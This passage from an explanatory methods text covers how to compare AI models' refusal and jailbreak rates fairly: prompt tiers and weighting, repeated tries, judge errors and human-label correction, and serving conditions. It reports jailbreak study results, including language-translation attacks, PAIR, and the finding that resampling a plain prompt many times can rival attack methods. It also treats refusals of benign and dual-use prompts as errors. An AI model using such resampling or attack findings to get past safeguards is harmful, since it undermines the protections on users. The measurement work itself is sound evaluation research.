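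The evidence for the crossing between tiers is fairly good. Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 if we count each prompt's five trials as a single response and ignore the pairing. But this pair is one of 171 among the 19 models, and it stands out because it crosses, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

A single odds ratio summarizes data like these poorly because it averages very different ratios across the prompt tiers. The ratio of 21 between Anthropic's models and all others, discussed in the previous section, drops to 12.9 when Weidener and colleagues leave out the dual-use tier. Calculated from the raw rates, the ratio is about 5 for benign prompts, about 68 for borderline prompts, and infinite for dual-use prompts, which Anthropic's models refused every time.

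J is also flawed, because it treats refusing a dual-use prompt as correct. Those prompts keep a legitimate research context, so a model that answers one isn't clearly unsafe. A second version of J replaces them with the benchmark's 15 clearly harmful prompts, which changes the ranking a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.13 to 0.92, and it ranks third on Weidener and colleagues' public leaderboard, which uses this version.

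The definition of a refusal matters too. The paper's methods section counts direct refusals and non-responses, but its results count direct and indirect refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31% under one definition and 42% under the other. The overall rate is still a poor measure of discrimination, since Kimi ranks near the bottom on either version of J.

### Reporting a gap that varies

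The simplest remedy is to publish the overall figure along with each model's rate in every difficulty group or risk tier, and the difference between models with its interval. Readers can then see whether the models' ranking reverses between groups, and anyone with a different mix of prompts can reweight the rates to match it. But with only 47 prompts per tier, as in RefusalBench, the interval for the difference between two models can easily extend 15 or 20 percentage points either way.

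An overall figure also needs stated weights. Equal weights are a choice like any other, and so is the mix that happened to be in the benchmark. RefusalBench weights its three tiers equally, which makes Opus 4.6 stricter than GPT-5.5 by 9 points. A research company whose requests are 70% benign, 15% borderline and 15% dual-use would get

- GPT-5.5: 0.70 × 57.9% + 0.15 × 51.9% + 0.15 × 87.7% = 61.5%
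- Opus 4.6: 0.70 × 33.3% + 0.15 × 91.5% + 0.15 × 100.0% = 52.0%

and would find GPT-5.5 stricter by 9 points. If the other two tiers have equal shares, the order changes when benign prompts pass about 51% of the mix. That break-even share is worth reporting whenever two models cross, because a reader who doesn't know their exact mix often knows which side of it they are on.

The standard error changes with the weights:

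standard error = √(Σ w² × s²)

where w is a group's weight and s is the standard error of the difference in that group. In the crossing case with 100 shared easy prompts and 100 shared hard ones, an 80/20 mix gives B minus A = −12 points, with an interval of −21 to −3. A 20/80 mix of the same responses gives +12, with an interval of 1 to 23. Both results are significant and they point in opposite directions, so an evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the data can pick the winner. The weights belong in the plan, along with the reason for them.

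Reweighting corrects only for the features that define the groups. It assumes that the hard prompts in the test resemble the hard prompts in the new population, even if their share differs. If the new prompts are hard for another reason, such as a different language or a new kind of attack, the gap between the models on hard prompts may also differ, and the evaluator has to test some of the new prompts.

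## Which errors remain when every model gets the same prompts?

Sending every model the same prompts removes differences between prompt sets, but the measured gap between models can still be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two jailbreak rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure those quantities validly. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding more patients would not fix that comparison. No serious medical researcher would make it, but similar mismatches are common in jailbreak research.

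The second condition can fail if the judge's verdicts don't match the criterion for a breach, or if the list of prompts doesn't represent the population of harmful requests well.

### Prompts that aren't harmful

Only one of the ten political prompts in Chu and colleagues' "harmful" set clearly violated policy. Many of the borderline ones only asked whether the model could do something and left out the details it would need to do it. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation and answered several others with generic advice or a request for more information. Chu and colleagues nevertheless reported that attacks succeeded most often in this category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. They put the success rate at over 80% of prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

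Pairing does not fix this. Suppose 60 of 200 prompts are harmless, and the judge counts any compliance as a breach. Models A and B each comply with 10% of the 140 harmful prompts, but A answers 95% of the harmless ones and B answers 50%. The measured jailbreak rates are

- A: (14 + 57)/200 = 35.5%
- B: (14 + 30)/200 = 22%

Model A looks 13.5 points less safe only because it is more helpful. The evaluator can prevent this error by checking every prompt against a written policy before the test and moving any harmless ones to the benign set, where refusals count against a model.

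A comparison on identical prompts can also be unfair if one developer trained its model on the benchmark's prompts. That model's refusal or jailbreak rate then no longer indicates how it handles new prompts. Keeping some prompts private reduces this risk.

### One try or many

A one-try rate and an at-least-once rate (the share of prompts that produce at least one breach in K tries) are different estimands, so two models can tie on one and differ widely on the other.

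Suppose A has a 10% chance of a breach on every prompt. B has a 50% chance on a fifth of the prompts and never breaches on the rest. If x is a model's chance of a breach on one try at a given prompt, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one breach in K tries is

1 − (1 − x)^K

Averaging this over the prompts gives the following rates:

| Tries per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
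| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 50 | 99% | 20% |

B's rate can never exceed 20%, because four fifths of the prompts never succeed against it, while A's rate approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If A's chance were 8% on every prompt instead of 10%, A would be safer than B on one try but much less safe on ten, when 57% of prompts would have succeeded against A and 20% against B.

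An evaluator can't calculate the at-least-once rate from the overall one-try rate alone. Putting B's average of 10% into the formula gives 65% for ten tries, more than three times the correct figure. The evaluator needs replicates and should estimate the rate separately for each prompt. If a prompt drew 2 breaches in 20 responses, a random ten of those 20 would include at least one breach 76% of the time. Averaging such figures over the prompts gives an unbiased estimate. Putting that prompt's observed 10% into the formula instead gives 65%, and this shortcut underestimates the rate on average.

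The one-try rate suits questions about ordinary use, and the at-least-once rate suits questions about persistent attackers. The number of tries must be the same across the comparison, including for the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and their judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating the plain prompt may work nearly as well as the best of these methods and better than most of them.

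Changing the number of responses allowed per request can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. The first attack had a 32% success rate with one response per request, and the second had a 64% success rate with up to 25. When both were limited to five responses, the first attack's rate was 66% and the second's was 16%. The new limit also cut the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

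Depending on the study, "top-1" can mean the share of requests on which at least one of several attack templates works, or the success rate of the single best template. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first figure is 100% and the second is 10%.

### Errors by the judge

Even with the right prompts and a clear estimand, the judge mislabels some responses. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual breaches that it labels as breaches. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it labels as breaches. The measured rate includes the breaches it catches and the safe responses it wrongly flags:

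expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate and the judge is equally accurate on both. Their figures imply these error rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True jailbreak rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

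The judge misses more of model A's breaches and wrongly flags more of model B's safe responses, which creates a 14-point gap between equally safe models. With 1,000 prompts, even the unpaired 95% interval runs from about 10 to 18 points. More prompts would only narrow the interval around this false gap.

The judge labels responses, and two models respond differently to the same prompt, so pairing cancels only the labeling errors that both responses share. If alarming words in a prompt lead the judge to wrongly flag both responses, the difference is still zero, but if the judge misreads one model's style, the error stays in the difference.

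If TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the judge can't create a gap, but it shrinks a real one:

expected measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 10 points comes out as 8.

False positives matter most when breaches are rare. Suppose models A and B each breach 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of the breaches, but its false positive rate is 1% for A and 3% for B. The expected measured rates are 1.9% and 3.9%, so B appears to breach about twice as often as A. The judge's accuracy is still about 99% on A and 97% on B, so high accuracy on each model doesn't rule out this error.

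A judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for breaches, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

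Judges with similar overall accuracy can also err in different directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten language models checked 600 answers to difficult questions against the correct answers, using different instructions and levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3% of the errors with short instructions and 52.4% with long ones. At the average error rate of 3.5%, the errors made with short instructions would raise the measured share of correct answers by about 2 points, while those made with long instructions would hardly change it.

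The most lenient judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came from the same company as the model that wrote the answers, so its leniency may reflect favouritism towards related models. The task was also easier than judging safety, since every judge was given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff set most of the reference labels by near-unanimous vote among the judges, so the judges' true accuracy could be lower.

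### Correcting the judge with human labels

An evaluator can remove the judge's bias by having people label a random subset of each model's responses:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) on the subset

In the 80% accuracy example, human labels average 4 points higher than the judge's for A's responses and 10 points lower for B's. The corrected rates are 46 + 4 = 50% for A and 60 − 10 = 50% for B, so the false gap disappears.

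The correction adds noise because it depends on the smaller set of human labels. With 1,000 responses per model, 200 human labels, and a judge that is 80% accurate, the standard error of each corrected rate is about 3.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 3.5, so the judge adds little precision. A judge with 95% accuracy would reduce the standard error to about 2.1 points, which would take roughly 550 human labels without a judge.

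It makes sense to have humans label both models' responses to the same subset of prompts, so that the correction keeps the pairing. The evaluator then averages the judge's differences between the models over all prompts and adds the average amount by which the differences in the human labels exceed the judge's on that subset.

Another method estimates TPR and FPR from the human labels and solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

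true rate = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. The method becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by their difference. It also needs error rates for the specific model being corrected. Correcting B with A's rates would give (0.60 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

When breaches are rare, a random subset contains too few of them. If a model breaches 1% of the time, 200 of its responses include about two breaches. A better approach is for people to read every response that the judge flagged, plus a random sample of the others. In the rare-breach example, the judge flags about 19 of A's 1,000 responses and 39 of B's, so reading them all adds little work. The evaluator must then weight each result by the inverse of the response's chance of being sampled. If people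 read 200 of the roughly 981 responses that the judge passed for A, each missed breach they find counts as about five.

An evaluator can use human labels to correct the judge, but only to the labelers' own standard. If the labelers disagree about what counts as a breach, the evaluator has to settle the criterion first.

### Three judging procedures, one set of attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the measured success rate of jailbreak attacks depends on the judging procedure. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and judged the results in three ways. The first counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which gave an average success rate of 68.3% across all attacks and models. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences and gave an average of 20.0%. The third had a larger language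 model, Qwen3-30B, rate whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was, which gave an average of 26.8%.

No scoring procedure was consistently the strictest. One attack scored zero with the classifier on all three models but averaged 37.3% with Qwen3-30B. The rankings of attacks also reversed. An attack that translates requests into less common languages ranked first with phrase matching, at 96.0%, and last with Qwen3-30B, at 2.7%. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

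The overall order of the three models did not change. These averages over the eight attacks come from the published results:

| Model | Phrase matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

The size of the gaps between models did depend on the judge. Qwen3-8B's rate was 29 points above Llama 2's with phrase matching but only 3 points above it with the classifier. On single attacks, the order could also reverse. On PAIR, an automated attack, the classifier gave Llama 2 a rate of 60% and Vicuna 44%, while Qwen3-30B, used as the judge, gave them 8% and 34%. A stable order across three very different models is therefore weak evidence that any one judge can separate two similar models.

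Nguyen and colleagues don't claim any of these differences are statistically significant, and they had no independent labels for checking which procedure was right. They also did not fully document which responses each procedure scored. When an attack produced several responses, phrase matching counted a success if any of them passed, while the classifier scored one that a separate program had selected. Some of the disagreement may come from this selection. Qwen3-30B also helped run two of the attacks, so it wasn't an independent judge of them.

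Judge errors accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and these errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 safe responses. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one try per request, all three procedures gave a rate of zero. Over 100 tries, they gave 100%, 80% and 50%, while an informal reading of the responses suggested about 42%. The model did comply with some requests when asked often enough, but much of the 100% came from incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase. An evaluator who reports at-least-once rates should therefore validate the judge on complete sets of K responses as well as on single responses.

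### When one judgement affects the next

Evaluators sometimes save money by giving an AI judge many responses in a single session, but its labels are then no longer independent. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 sessions, each with a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. The other two models showed the same tendency, and their decisions still had an effect up to three proposals later.

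The order in which a judge sees items can matter much more. In the statistical model that Li and Ding fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings, the first of six equally good proposals has a 91% chance of acceptance, and the second has a 42% chance. If an evaluator always showed the judge the response from model A before the one from model B, an effect like this could outweigh any real difference between the models. The effect may be weaker for safety labels, which Li and Ding did not study.

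It is simplest to judge each response in its own session. If that costs too much, the evaluator can mix both models' responses in every session, shuffle them, and repeat with new orders. A Latin square in which each response follows every other equally often balances the order exactly. In simulations with six items, such squares made a judge with a strong first-position effect 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to pick the best item, with no measurable improvement for a judge without that effect. Because labels from the same session are related, the evaluator should group them by session when calculating the standard error.

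Li and Ding show that shuffling and averaging usually finds the best single item if it is far enough ahead, but can mislead when comparing two groups. In one simulation, two groups of 15 items had the same average quality in log-odds, but quality varied more in one group. A test based on average ratings found a difference in 18% of runs with 30 sessions and 55% of runs with 150, instead of the intended 5%.

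This criticism depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average log-odds of acceptance, and groups with the same average log-odds can have different average rates. Averaging the labels estimates the rate difference without this bias, but an evaluator who wants a difference in log-odds should fit a model that includes order and session effects.

### Conditions that differ between models

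The models may also run under different conditions. Interleaving (sending each prompt to all the models within a few minutes) balances conditions that change over time and affect every model, but it can't remove a lasting difference between two services.

Models that get the same test prompts may still have different system prompts, which are the instructions a company or evaluator places before the conversation. Garg and colleagues found that a single added note can change refusal rates by more than 10 points. If model A runs with its company's safety instructions and model B runs with none, the evaluation compares two combinations of model and system prompt. Using the same system prompt for both is better for comparing the models, while using each company's own is better for comparing the products people use. The evaluation report should include the exact text of each system prompt or say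 that the provider doesn't disclose it.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count blocks by a provider's filter, a separate program that may stop a prompt before it reaches the model or stop the response afterwards. A block counts as a refusal if the evaluator is testing the service, but as a missing response if the evaluator is testing only the model, because the evaluator can't see the model's own response.

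Missing responses can reverse a comparison if they are more common on difficult prompts. Suppose model A answers all 500 prompts and breaches on 80, or 16%. Model B answers only 450 and breaches on 60, or 13.3%, so B looks safer. But on the 450 prompts that both answered, A breached on only 50, or 11.1%, so A is safer on those prompts. Over all 500 prompts, B's rate could be anywhere from 12% if all the missing responses would have been safe to 22% if all would have been breaches. The evaluator can't tell which model is safer on the full set without finding out why the responses are missing.

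If a network fault caused some calls to fail, the evaluator can resend those prompts. Interleaving the models' calls helps because an outage on the evaluator's side then affects all the models on much the same prompts. Interleaving doesn't help if a filter blocks particular content. Resending a blocked prompt until it gets through gives that model extra tries, which moves its one-try rate toward an at-least-once rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording every failed call and retry, along with the model version and system instructions.

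A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Interleaving helps reveal a change to one model, though it can't correct for it. If B's rate jumps halfway through a shuffled test while A's stays level on the same prompts, B or its service has probably changed. Sending a small fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end makes such a jump easier to spot. If the update happens between two separate tests, neither test will show a jump, so last month's results may not describe the model that now has the same name.

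The same model can give different answers to the same prompt depending on how busy its server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to small models under different batch settings, always at temperature zero. In the first experiment, with three models, 0.51% of the safety labels changed. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were errors by the automated scorer, such as misreading a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

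In a wider test of 15 models, without the same manual correction, between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed. A separate experiment found no overall effect from the other requests in a batch, but it could reliably detect only effects of about 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 labels that changed in a clear direction, 28 became less safe. This pattern deserves a larger test, particularly because Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

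Rounding seems to be the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 of the prompts whose labels had changed in the first experiment. The labels of 22 changed again with the standard software, but none changed with a version that does the calculations the same way for every batch size.

If 0.16% of labels change, a model's rate can move by at most 0.16 percentage points, which is negligible next to a gap of several points. Such changes could matter for a claim about one prompt, or for models that breach only once in a thousand responses. Interleaving spreads busy and quiet periods across the prompts, but each provider's servers have their own traffic and batch settings. Only an evaluator who runs the models on their own hardware can keep those settings the same across models.
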